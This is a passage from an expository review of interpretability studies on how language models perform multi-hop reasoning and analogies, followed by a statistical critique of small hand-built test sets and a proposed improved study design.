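Here, the number of hops is a label for the set of statements. If the average angle rises from 40 to 46 degrees with *top* and from 40 to 44 degrees with *next*, only 2 degrees of the 6-degree increase with *top* can be due to the added hops.

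The model also has to answer the questions correctly. Two people in each prompt report to nobody, so a model that guessed between them would be right half the time. The researcher should therefore choose a model that scores well above 50% and compare only sets of names for which it answers every version correctly. Small models may not meet this requirement, in which case the researcher can't use them to test the hypothesis.

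The same comparison works for path length, for the depth at which the prediction settles, and for the ratio of path length to straight-line distance used in *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics*. If the prediction settles later with more hops but the turning angle stays the same, the angle doesn't capture a real difference in layer use. If neither changes, the angle still fails as a measure of difficulty. If the angle rises with each hop, the researcher should repeat the test with another template, such as objects inside boxes, to check whether the result depends on using sentences about bosses.

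## Models trained from scratch on synthetic tasks

Balesni and colleagues ruled out memorised answers by teaching pretrained models invented facts. Other researchers invent a small world of entities and relations and train a model from scratch on little else. They know every fact the model has seen, so they can withhold the answers to the test questions and leave out anything that would allow a shortcut. They can also test the model throughout training to see when a skill appears, and change one condition at a time, such as the number of layers. But the model learns little besides the task, so a model trained on ordinary text may solve similar problems differently.

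### Matching two categories of entities

In the analogy between the solar system and the atom, the Sun corresponds to the nucleus because each has the same role in its own system. Minegishi and colleagues turned this idea into a task with abstract symbols. The default version has two categories of ten entities. Every ordered pair in the first category gets a random relation label, and the corresponding pair in the second category gets the same label. The model learns to predict the last symbol in three kinds of sequence:

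| Kind of fact | Sequence |
|---|---|
| Single | entity, relation, second entity |
| Composed | entity, first relation, second relation, third entity |
| Analogical | entity, mapping symbol *f*, its counterpart in the other category |

The researchers withheld a tenth of the composed and analogical facts for testing. To find a withheld counterpart, the model has to use the pattern of relations that the two entities share.

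A transformer with one layer and one attention head learned in a fixed order, first memorising the training facts, then solving new compositions, and only later solving new analogies. Learning analogies was much more fragile than learning compositions. It failed with only 100 relation labels, with 90% of the analogical facts withheld, or with too many single facts removed. Strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights, prevented the model from learning analogies but not compositions. Larger models were not reliably better, and deeper ones did well only after the researchers adjusted the learning rate.

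The number of labels matters because ten entities form only 90 ordered pairs. With the default 10,000 labels, nearly every label belongs to a single pair in each category. If two entities in different categories both start a fact with the same label, they are therefore almost certainly counterparts. A real relation such as *author of* holds for many pairs, which makes counterparts harder to identify.

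The default test is also tiny. Each run tests only one of ten analogical facts, and the results are averaged over three runs. A version with 100 entities also learned analogies, so the main result is less likely to be luck.

### Dirichlet energy

To find out what changes inside the model, Minegishi and colleagues measured how close counterparts are in the embedding table. *Dirichlet energy* adds up the squared distances between linked entities:

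E = Σ A(i, j) × |h(i) − h(j)|²

Here h(i) is the embedding of entity i, and A(i, j) is 1 if entities i and j are counterparts and 0 otherwise.

For example, *Sun* might be at (0, 0), *nucleus* at (3, 4) and *planet* at (1, 0). Only *Sun* and *nucleus* are counterparts, so the energy is 3² + 4² = 25, with the pair counted once. The position of *planet* has no effect. If training moves *nucleus* to (1, 1), the energy falls to 2.

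Energy also depends on the length of the vectors. Halving all the coordinates would reduce it from 25 to 6.25 without changing the arrangement. Low energy means that counterparts are close together, but the step from entity to counterpart could still differ between pairs. Conversely, if every counterpart lay 10 units to the right of its entity, the same step would solve every analogy, yet each pair would add 100 to the energy.

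### Attention and vector addition

The researchers therefore also examined how the model gets from an entity to its counterpart. The input is the source entity followed by *f*. Attention copies information about the source to the position of *f*, and the residual stream adds it to the embedding of *f*. If the embeddings are well aligned, the sum is close to the target:

target ≈ source + f

This is the parallelogram arithmetic used for word analogies, with *f* as the learned offset. To test it, the researchers computed:

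parallelism = cos[target − source, f]

A value of 1 means *f* points exactly from the source to the target. The target vector here comes from the output matrix, because the model uses that matrix to score possible answers.

During training, the energy fell and attention from *f* to the source rose before the model could solve new analogies. Parallelism rose along with the model's success. With 1,000 labels, the model learned to solve analogies, then gradually lost the ability as the energy rose again. The energy therefore tracks both the gain and the loss of the ability, but the evidence is mostly correlational, as Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge. A causal test would change the vector for *f* and check whether the model's answer changes to the entity that the sum predicts.

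### Similar layer patterns in pretrained models

A pretrained model can't have aligned embeddings for entities invented for a prompt, so any alignment has to develop across its layers. Minegishi and colleagues looked for this alignment in the two- and nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models. In their prompt, entity 1 has relation *a* to entity 2 and *b* to entity 3, and entity 6 has relation *a* to entity 4 and *b* to entity 7. The prompt then matches entity 1 with entity 6, and the model has to name the counterpart of entity 3, which is entity 7.

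The smaller model gave the right answer a probability of 0.74. In both models, the energy between counterparts fell in the later layers while the probability of the right answer, measured with the logit lens, rose. Llama models behaved similarly, as did the larger Gemma model on 868 multiple-choice analogies in ordinary language.

The invented prompts, however, allow easier solutions. In all the printed versions the researchers used to compare layers, the right answer is the last entity listed in its category, and the entity in the question is the last in its own, so a model could answer by matching positions. The longer prompts also give every other correspondence first, so a model could choose the only entity left unmatched. Shuffling the lists and leaving some entities unmatched would remove both shortcuts. The format matters too, since simplifying the entity names to bare numbers cut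 the probability of the right answer from 0.74 to 0.09.

Performance peaked at later layers when there were more entities. This could mean that harder analogies need more depth, but those prompts were also longer. The fall in energy needs to be compared with a baseline from unrelated pairs, because the states of all the entities may have moved closer together. The comparison with pretrained models did not test whether those models add a vector for the mapping.

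### A theory of how properties transfer

In *Feature Resemblance*, Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026) explain mathematically why training would align two entities in a simpler kind of analogy. They define an analogical argument as inferring that two entities that share some properties are likely to share another. For example, chairs and sofas are both used for resting, and a sofa is furniture, so a chair is probably furniture too.

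Their model reads only an entity and a relation. Attention weights the two tokens by α and β, a matrix V transforms them, and a second matrix W scores the possible answers:

scores = W(αV × entity + βV × relation)

After training on the facts that chairs and sofas are both for resting, V maps them to nearly the same vector. Replacing *sofa* with *chair* then hardly changes the scores, so training W to label a sofa as furniture also makes it label a chair as furniture. Xu and colleagues prove that training on all the facts together produces this alignment and makes every test inference succeed.

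They also prove that the inference depends on the order in which the model learns the facts. It succeeds if the model learns the shared property first, but fails if the model learns that chairs are for resting and that sofas are furniture before it learns that sofas are for resting. The table gives success rates for GPT-2 trained on artificial facts and for pretrained models fine-tuned on sentences.

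| Training order | GPT-2 | Llama-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All facts together | 100% | 73% | 85% | 84% |
| Shared property first | 100% | 86% | 72% | 75% |
| Shared property completed last | 0.7% | 53% | 33% | 34% |

In the proof, the failure comes partly from the set-up, because V stays fixed during the second stage and can no longer align the two entities. The GPT-2 result is better evidence because all the model's weights could change. The fine-tuned models are harder to interpret because they may already have learned that a chair is furniture. For Qwen3-8B, ordinary cosine similarities did not separate the training orders well, so the researchers switched to a measure based on the strongest 20% of feed-forward activations.

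The proof also requires that word embeddings start at right angles to one another, that vectors have very many dimensions, and that the starting weights and learning steps are small. Attention must finish training before W begins. For joint training, the facts about shared properties must also appear more often than the others, although the experiments worked without this. The model does not represent word order or handle longer sentences, and it has no nonlinear feed-forward block.

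Xu and colleagues extend the theory to two-hop reasoning. An example from Balesni and colleagues' experiments uses the facts *Russ is married to Hay* and *Hay was born in Showing*. The simplified model learns to link Russ to Hay's birthplace only if training also includes an *identity bridge*, a fact such as *Hay is Hay*. GPT-2 answered 99.7% of two-hop tests correctly with identity bridges and none without them. This fits Balesni and colleagues' suspicion that learning to write *Hay* as an answer does not prepare a model to look up facts about Hay.

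But the test question contains only the starting entity and the second relation, as in *Russ was born in*. A model that answers *Showing* has given the birthplace of Russ's spouse as his own, which is different from answering a question about his spouse. So the result doesn't show that models need identity bridges when a question names both relations.

### The training data needed for each extra hop

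Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, did use questions that name every relation, such as *Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?* (They are not the Yao and colleagues who replaced France with China.) They trained GPT-2 Small from scratch on text about 500 people and 20 relations. The text stated each individual fact and included some of the possible questions with their answers, and they tested the model on other questions.

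| Hops | Smallest tested number of training questions that gave over 80% accuracy | All possible questions | Share in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20,000 | 40,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 200,000 | 800,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 2,000,000 | 16,000,000 | 12.5% |

Even with one million four-hop questions, accuracy was only 6.3%. The researchers conclude that the data needed grows exponentially with the number of hops. In a smaller world with ten relations, the model needed 4,000, 20,000 and 80,000 questions as the chains got longer. Three chain lengths are limited evidence for a growth law, and the two-hop figure may be too high because the researchers tested only one amount of two-hop data. The model needs a smaller share of the possible questions with each added hop, so it does learn something general.

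Yao and colleagues attribute the growth to the number of relation combinations, which rises from 400 for two hops to 160,000 for four. When they allowed only one relation in each of the first two steps, 20,000 four-hop questions were enough. However, the model could then have stored those two steps as a single fact, so it may also have had fewer facts to combine.

Training on easier questions first greatly reduced the number of four-hop questions a model needed. A model trained on two-hop, then three-hop, then four-hop questions needed only 100,000 four-hop questions, plus 132,000 easier ones. Mixing the same easier questions with the four-hop ones from the start helped much less.

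### One look-up after another

Yao and colleagues then examined the model that had learned four-hop questions. Linear probes could read all three bridge entities and the answer at the last token, but not reliably at any other position. To test whether the model used this information, the researchers replaced the last token's state with one from a question that had a different entity at a single hop. Replacing the first entity had the most effect at layer 1, and replacing the second had an effect mainly at layers 2 and 3. The effects for the third and fourth entities came at progressively later layers. This pattern would be expected if the model worked hop by hop, because it would no longer need the first entity once it had found the second.

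The researchers then trained shallower models in the smaller world to see whether longer chains need more layers.

| Hops | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 96% | 97% | 100% |
| 3 | 13% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 25% | 38% | 83% | 95% |

Models needed three layers to reach 90% accuracy on two-hop problems, four layers on three-hop problems and five layers on four-hop problems. These preliminary results fit a linear increase in layers with the number of hops, but again cover only three chain lengths.

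The researchers also prove a lower bound on the number of layers, L, for k hops:

L ≥ k / (8pdH)

Here p is the number of bits used for each number, d is the length of a hidden state and H is the number of attention heads per layer. The relations come before the person's name in each question, so their hidden states can't depend on the name. The last few tokens must collect information about the whole chain of relations through attention, and each head can carry only a limited number of bits. The proof assumes the starting name does not affect where the model attends, and it applies to the hardest sets of relations.

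The bound grows linearly with k but is extremely weak. For GPT-2 Small with 16-bit numbers, 8pdH is about 1.2 million, so the formula would require a second layer only for chains of more than 1.2 million hops. Therefore, only the experiments provide evidence that a fourth hop needs another layer.

### Bridge entities that are readable before the model can use them

Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, trained an eight-layer GPT-2 on abstract facts and two-hop questions. At checkpoints where the model was still only memorising, they could read the bridge entity at layer 5 with the logit lens in 92% of cases where the first fact also appeared in two-hop training questions. Yet the model could not answer new two-hop questions, so a readable bridge entity was not enough for reasoning.

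When the model began to answer the questions, its hidden states for the same bridge entity in different questions came to point in similar directions. The researchers could then move such a state into another question and get the answer that followed from the inserted entity. This supports measuring the similarity of hidden states as well as decoding them, provided the researcher knows which states should match.

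The model also learned to use some facts as the first hop even though they had never appeared in a two-hop training question. It could use a fact as the second hop only if that fact had appeared as the second hop in training.

### Why pretrained models look less regular

These small models look up facts in a much more regular order than the one found with Patchscopes in pretrained models. On four-hop questions, Liu and colleagues could often decode the answer from Llama 3 8B before they could decode the first bridge entity. Several differences in the training data could explain why the small models are more regular.

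Pretraining text may repeat a fact in thousands of forms. It may also state the result of a chain of facts directly, for instance by mentioning Yoko Ono in an article about *Imagine*. Yao and colleagues withheld the test questions from training, so the model had no such statements to recall. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which pretrained models still answered some multi-hop questions after researchers had removed the first fact. Shortcuts would have a similar effect because they bypass the bridge entities.

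A model may also store the same fact at several depths. In Yao and colleagues' world, people form five tiers, every relation leads to the next tier up, and every question starts at the bottom. A fact about someone in the second tier is therefore always the second hop, so the model needs to store it at only one depth. In ordinary language, the same fact can be the first step in one question and the third in another. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (2025) found some support for the idea that transformers learn two-hop reasoning by memorising the relevant facts twice. Ye and colleagues' finding that a model needs training on a fact as a second hop is consistent with this. If a pretrained model has several copies of a fact, the layer where an entity becomes readable may depend on which copy the model uses.

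The tools also differ. Yao and colleagues trained probes and replaced states, while Liu and colleagues recorded the first layer at which Patchscopes produced an entity, a measure sensitive to chance matches. To separate these explanations, researchers could train Yao and colleagues' model on questions that start in any tier, add direct statements of some answers, and use both sets of tools to check whether either change makes the order irregular.

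### What carries over to larger models

Some results from small models hold at larger scale. *Physics of Language Models* found that Canon layers, which mix each token's state with those of the three tokens before it, helped models with fewer than 100 million parameters on synthetic tasks. In transformers with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters trained on ordinary text, these layers raised average benchmark scores by 0.8 to 1.5 points. Yao and colleagues saw the same growth in required training data when they fine-tuned a pretrained GPT-2 and when they trained versions with up to 770 million parameters from scratch.

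In *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (2026), reinforcement learning on fictional questions raised scores on real multi-hop benchmarks that shared no facts with the training data. This shows that a skill can transfer from invented facts to real ones, but not that the same layers or mechanisms are responsible.

Ordinary pretraining may also fail to teach a skill that models can learn from synthetic data. According to *Physics of Language Models*, a small transformer with Canon layers quickly learned to retrieve facts over several hops almost perfectly when its training data included examples. But even the 8-billion-parameter transformers trained on ordinary text scored only about 50% on the two-hop birth-year question, and adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of their advantage over guessing.

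No experiment has yet shown that pretrained models solve the invented analogies by adding a vector for the mapping, or that they need identity bridges to combine facts. These studies also don't test whether reasoning bends the layer path, as Pandey and colleagues propose. Yao and colleagues' four-hop model would suit that test because patching has already shown roughly where each look-up happens. If look-ups bend the path, the last token's path should turn most sharply around those layers, and the turns should disappear in questions of the same length that need only one hop.

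## What a small hand-built test set can support

Hand-built test sets tend to be small because each prompt takes work to write and filters remove most candidates. Pandey and colleagues use 30 prompts per family and 15 ambiguous words. A set this size is enough to detect a large difference between those particular prompts, but conclusions about analogies, multi-step questions or ambiguous words in general need much more data.

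### Power with 30 prompts or 15 pairs

The *power* of a test is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%. For two groups of n prompts and a test at the 5% level, the smallest difference that gives 80% power is about:

d = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n)

Here d is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation. The 1.96 is the significance cut-off in standard errors, and 0.84 is the extra margin needed to exceed it 80% of the time. For two groups of 30, d is 0.72, or 0.74 after a small correction for estimating the standard deviation from the same data. For two groups of 15, such as ambiguous and unambiguous word pairs, d is 1.06 with the same correction.

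In GPT-2, the reported turning angles of multi-step questions and rewordings differ by more than five standard deviations, so 30 prompts per family are plenty. The difference between analogies and sentences with ambiguous words is only about 0.3 standard deviations. A study with 30 prompts per family would detect a difference that small less than a quarter of the time, and reaching 80% power would take about 160 per family. Any significant result from the smaller study would also exaggerate the difference, because with 30 prompts per family only observed differences above 0.52 standard deviations are significant.

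Even if the two senses separated in all 15 pairs, some ambiguous words could still be exceptions. If a share p of all ambiguous words were exceptions, the chance of drawing 15 words without one would be (1 − p)^15. This chance is 5% when p is 18%, so a perfect result wouldn't rule out exception rates up to about 18%. Lowering that limit to 5% would require 59 words without an exception. The calculation also assumes a random sample of ambiguous words, but *bank* and *bat* are textbook examples. Pandey and colleagues report only averages for their 15 pairs, so the number that fit the pattern is unknown.

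### Rewordings of the same word

These calculations treat every prompt as independent. Ten words in three rewordings each make 30 prompts, but *a cat* and *the cat* are likely to give similar results, so the second adds little information. For N prompts with m prompts per word, the number of independent prompts that would be equally informative is:

effective number = N / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

The within-word correlation, ρ, is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between words. If ρ is 0.7, the 30 prompts are equivalent to 12.5 independent ones (30/2.4), and the smallest difference the test can reliably detect rises from 0.74 to about 1.2 standard deviations. More rewordings of the same ten words would add little, since even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only about 14 independent prompts (10/0.7). Adding ten more words, with three rewordings each, would double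 the effective number to 25.

The five rewordings that Pandey and colleagues print all contain *cat*. If the whole family consisted of five rewordings for each of six words, and ρ were again 0.7, its 30 prompts would give about as much information as eight independent ones. The turning angles of rewordings vary less than those of other families, with standard deviations of 0.05 to 0.06 radians compared with 0.08 to 0.12. Repeated words could explain this, although short prompts may just vary less. The gap between rewordings and multi-step questions is too large to disappear even with eight effective prompts, but smaller gaps might.

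The simplest remedy is to average the rewordings of each word and test one value per word.

### From the chosen prompts to the language

Researchers can also go wrong by generalising from the words they chose to all the words they could have chosen. In 1973, the psychologist Herbert Clark called this the *language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) explains it with a thought experiment. Suppose that people are equally good at spelling nouns and verbs. One experimenter picks a set of each and finds that people spell the nouns better. Another picks different words and finds the opposite. Both results are statistically significant and would hold up with new participants tested on the same words, but neither is true of nouns and verbs in general.

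Agreement between GPT-2, TinyLlama and Qwen2.5 doesn't show that a result would hold for other prompts. All three models were given the same 30 prompts, so any peculiarity of those prompts could affect all of them.

Ball and colleagues measured how much the wording of a question and the words in a list can affect GPT-4's accuracy at counting. When asked how often *mango* appears in a list of 15 items made up of *mango* and *peach*, GPT-4 was correct in 61.2% of 500 trials. Putting the list before the question instead of after it raised accuracy to 88.6%, a change more than six times the first figure's usual margin of error of 4.3 percentage points. With 20 items, replacing the two fruits with *airedale* and *aspidistra* lowered accuracy from 48.2% to 29.6%. The usual margin covers only the random choice of lists, so Ball and colleagues call it a lower bound on the real uncertainty. They tested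 an older model's answers, and hidden states may be more or less sensitive to wording.

All three analogies that Pandey and colleagues print use the template *A is to B as C is to*. If every one of 30 such prompts had a larger turning angle than every one of 30 rewordings, an exact Mann-Whitney test would give a p-value of about 2 in 100 quadrillion. We still wouldn't know whether the difference holds for prompts like *What Paris is to France, Tokyo is to*, or for any other template.

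A calculation with invented numbers shows how serious the error can be. Suppose analogies and rewordings have the same average turning angle over all possible templates. The standard deviation is 0.10 radians between templates, and the same between prompts within a template. A study uses one template per family and 30 prompts per template.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Standard error of the difference, ignoring templates | 0.10 × √(2/30) = 0.026 |
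| Real standard error, including the choice of templates | √2 × √(0.10² + 0.10²/30) = 0.144 |
| Chance of a significant difference | About 72%, instead of 5% |

More prompts in the same template would make this worse, because the calculated standard error would shrink while the real one would barely change. Six templates with five prompts each would reduce the real standard error to 0.063. In simulations of experiments with people, Forster and Dickinson report in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* that tests that ignored the variation between words or between participants could, in extreme cases, produce false positives at least ten times as often as intended.

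The standard remedy is a *mixed-effects model*, which treats items and templates as samples from larger populations:

angle = family average + template deviation + item deviation + remainder

The deviations are *random effects*. The model estimates how much they vary and includes that variation in the uncertainty about the family average. *Linear models and linear mixed effects models in R with linguistic applications* (2013) describes the item deviation as a separate baseline for each item, which accounts for whatever makes that item unusual. The method is standard in psycholinguistics and is now also used in tests of language models. *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* (2024), for example, treats both the test items and the language models as random effects when it analyses accuracy.

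If a family has only one template, no statistical model can separate that template's deviation from the family average. *DEPART* (2026), which compares seven language models across 54 languages, leaves out one effect for a similar reason. It has only one observation for each combination of model, benchmark and language, so it can't separate that effect from noise.

Scott and colleagues followed part of this advice. They treated each word pair as a random effect for GPT-2, but for Llama and Qwen they used Kruskal-Wallis tests, which assume independent observations. Each pair contributed a value at every layer, so the p-values from those tests are probably too small.

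### Choosing a layer after seeing the results

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found activity in the salmon's brain that predicted the emotions in the photographs. The analysis had tested many small brain regions without correcting for the number of tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration with a BERT model whose weights were random. The analysis ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the model and tested whether components of its hidden states at each layer correlated with positive or negative sentiment. Without correction, some correlations were significant at the 5% level, although the model had learned nothing.

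The same thing happens when a researcher tests every layer and reports the best one. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 28 layers. If the tests were independent and no layer had a real effect, the chance of at least one false positive would be:

1 − 0.95^28 = 76%

For GPT-2 Small's 12 layers, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be 46% if the layers were independent. Neighbouring layers have similar states, so the true figures are lower. If the 28 layers behaved like five independent tests, for instance, the chance would be 23%.

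One remedy is to compare the best layer with the best layers that chance would produce:

1. Compute the measure at every layer and record the largest value.
2. Shuffle the labels, such as *animal* and *vehicle*, and record the largest value again. Each word must keep its whole layer path, and all rewordings of a word must move together.
3. Repeat the shuffle B times and calculate the p-value.

p = (1 + number of shuffles that match or exceed the real maximum) / (B + 1)

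If 12 of 999 shuffles reach the real maximum, p is 13/1,000, or 0.013. Each shuffle keeps every layer path whole, so the test accounts for the correlation between layers. If the measure varies more at some layers than at others, the researcher should divide it at each layer by its spread across the shuffles before taking the maximum. Otherwise, the noisiest layers will supply most of the maxima.

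The other remedy is to choose the layer with one set of words and test it with another. Phrases that share a word must stay in the same set, so that *a cat* doesn't help to choose the layer on which *the cat* is tested. Splitting the words reduces statistical power. If half of each group of 30 is used to choose the layer, the smallest difference the test can reliably detect rises from 0.74 to 1.06.

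Pandey and colleagues report the peak of each convergence index and the layer where it occurs, but describe a correction only for comparisons across prompt families, not across layers. Picking the layer with the highest estimate inflates the peak value. In GPT-2, the peak for animals is 0.43, with a margin of 0.04 either way. If five layers all had a true value of 0.40 and independent errors of that size, the highest estimate would average 0.42. This bias is too small to explain the gap between peaks of about 0.4 and the 0.02 they found with random labels. It matters more for small effects and for claims about the exact layer of a peak.

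### Dataset sizes in probing studies

In *On the data requirements of probing*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) measured how many test sentences a researcher needs to tell two probing set-ups apart. They repeatedly drew subsets from a large dataset, ran both set-ups and counted how often a statistical test found a difference. They considered a test set large enough if the test found a difference in at least 80% of the draws.

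| Comparison | Task | Test sentences |
|---|---|---|
| BERT against a damaged copy of BERT | Detecting swapped words | 256 were enough |
| GloVe against GloVe with moderate noise | Tense | 1,024 were enough |
| BERT against GloVe | Tense | 1,024 were too few, 4,096 were enough |
| GloVe against GloVe with less noise | Tense | Up to 16,384 |
| Linear probe against a small neural network | Detecting swapped words | About 16,400 were too few |

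In the last row, Zhu and colleagues conclude that the two set-ups probably don't differ, in which case no amount of data would reveal a difference. The damaged copy of BERT differed from the original by about 13 percentage points in most of their runs. BERT differed from GloVe by about 3 points, which is one sentence in a test set of 30.

Small pilot studies also predicted the required number of training sentences poorly. For BERT and GloVe, the formula gave about 300,000 based on one subset and 4.6 million based on another, although about 16,000 were enough in practice.

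These numbers don't carry over directly to distances and angles. A distance is a continuous measurement, whereas a probe's prediction for a sentence is only right or wrong, and well-matched prompts remove some of the variation found in ordinary sentences, so a large geometric effect can show up in far fewer prompts. But showing which of two layers or models represents a property slightly better probably takes hundreds or thousands of items.

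A larger dataset doesn't help if all its sentences are of one kind. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the meaning of single coordinates, or *neurons*, in BERT's last layer by finding the ten sentences that gave each one its highest values. Among 164,246 online questions, the top ten for neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, the top sentences described historical events and began with dates. In novels, they described people taking documents or other objects out of bags and pockets.

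Across four datasets, the neurons examined had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each. Both annotators found a pattern for 82% of random directions in BERT's vector space and 80% of neurons, so random directions seemed as meaningful as neurons. They also found patterns in 14% of randomly chosen sets of ten sentences. Bolukbasi and colleagues say the illusion arises partly because each dataset's sentences occupy their own region of the space, where nearby sentences resemble each other. They recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets.

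Their main results cover one layer of one model, and they studied single directions rather than distances between groups. But the warning still applies to hand-built prompts, which may occupy an even narrower region than a whole website's questions. A second set written by someone who hasn't seen the first would be a better check than another 30 prompts by the same person.

### Random networks as a baseline

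Statistical significance also depends on what a result is compared with. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compares trained models with 100 randomised copies. It uses the same p-value formula as the shuffle test, with B as the number of random networks.

In BERT, probes for the sentiment of film reviews did much better than guessing at every layer, but they weren't significantly better than probes on the random networks at any layer. A network with random weights still mixes the embeddings of the words in a review, and words such as *awful* may be enough to reveal the sentiment. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the random networks. The comparison measures what training adds, so the other layers may still contain this information, much of which is already available from the tokens themselves.

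A third experiment kept Pythia-160M's trained embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. Linear probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation, and random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end of the network. Trained layers instead raised the figure slightly, and by the last layers they were clearly better than random ones. This baseline suits studies of depth better than full randomisation because it separates the layers' contribution from the embedding table's.

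Pandey and colleagues used one untrained network per model. The formula can't give a p-value below 0.5 with one random network, and reaching 0.048 takes 20. Random networks need no training, so using 20 takes little compute for small models. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests rotating the hidden states at random, which takes even less compute. That baseline is useless for distances within a layer, because a rotation leaves all of them unchanged.

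### Advantages of small sets

A researcher can control a hand-built set exactly. It would be hard to find 60 sentences in ordinary text with an ambiguous word in the same position and a cue in the same place.

People can also read every item in a small test set. A reader of Scott and colleagues' list can find pairs such as *I need a pen for writing* and *I need a pen for pigs*, where the states of *pen* must be identical. This fault would be much harder to notice among 100,000 generated sentences.

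Replication takes little compute. Pandey and colleagues report that extracting the hidden states of all 150 prompts from all three models takes less than four hours on one consumer graphics card. Apart from rounding, hidden states don't vary randomly between runs, so another team can check the same numbers.

Small sets are good for finding counterexamples, and a single clear exception is enough to disprove a claim about all words. If 10% of ambiguous words break a supposed rule, a random set of 15 has a 79% chance of including at least one of them. Finding no exceptions among the 15 would not prove the rule.

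Small hand-built test sets also help researchers find ideas worth testing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts such exploratory work from its statistical requirements, which apply once a study presents its patterns as findings about how models work.

### An improved version of the 150-prompt study

A better design would compare each prompt with a control of its own instead of comparing families that differ in length and wording.

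| Family | Target | Matched control |
|---|---|---|
| Shared meaning | Animals, vehicles and emotions in short sentences | The same words in mixed groups, matched for frequency and number of tokens |
| Changed wording | *The company dismissed the lawyer* and *The firm sacked its attorney* | *The lawyer dismissed the company* |
| Analogy | *king is to queen as man is to* | *king is to Paris as man is to* |
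| Multi-step question | *The top boss above Ann is*, after a three-hop chain | *The next boss above Ann is*, after the same chain |
| Ambiguous word | *bank* in a water sentence and a money sentence | *hotel* in the same two sentences |

Each family would have 80 items, with 20 for choosing layers and finding faults and 60 for the final test. An item is a word, a pair of words or a set of facts, and rewordings of it don't count as separate items. With 60 differences between target and control, a test has 80% power to detect an average difference of about 0.37 standard deviations. If all 60 items show an effect, the 95% upper limit on the rate of exceptions is just under 5%. Analogies and multi-step questions would need a much longer list of candidates to leave 80 after filtering.

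Every family would have eight templates, and each item would appear in four of them, so the researcher could estimate how much the effect varies between templates. The full set would have about 4,000 prompts. At the speed Pandey and colleagues report, extracting the prompts' hidden states from the three models would take at most four and a half days on the same graphics card.

The researcher should publish the analysis plan before running the 60 test items. For each family, it would specify:

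- one measure, such as the average turning angle at the last token, and the tokens that count towards it
- the layer, chosen with the 20 pilot items, if the measure needs one
- the rules for excluding items
- a mixed-effects model of the difference between target and control, with items and templates as random effects
- a correction for 15 main tests, one for each family in each model
- a comparison with 100 networks that keep the trained embeddings but have random layers
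- the result that would count against the hypothesis.

The last step is an intervention. For an ambiguous word, the researcher would move the word's two states at the chosen layer to their midpoint, run the remaining layers, and measure how much the difference between the model's predictions at a later word shrinks. Moving the states equally far in random directions would show how much any disturbance of that size affects this difference. The researcher would repeat the procedure with control words such as *hotel*.

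If the distance reflects the choice of sense, removing it should affect ambiguous words more than the controls, and the effect should be larger for words whose senses are further apart. With 60 words, a test has 80% power to detect a correlation of about 0.35 between distance and effect, but the correlation would have to be about 0.67 for the same power with 15 words.

For multi-step questions, the researcher would replace the hidden state of an intermediate boss with that of someone from another chain. They would then check whether the layers where this changes the answer are also the layers where the path turns most.
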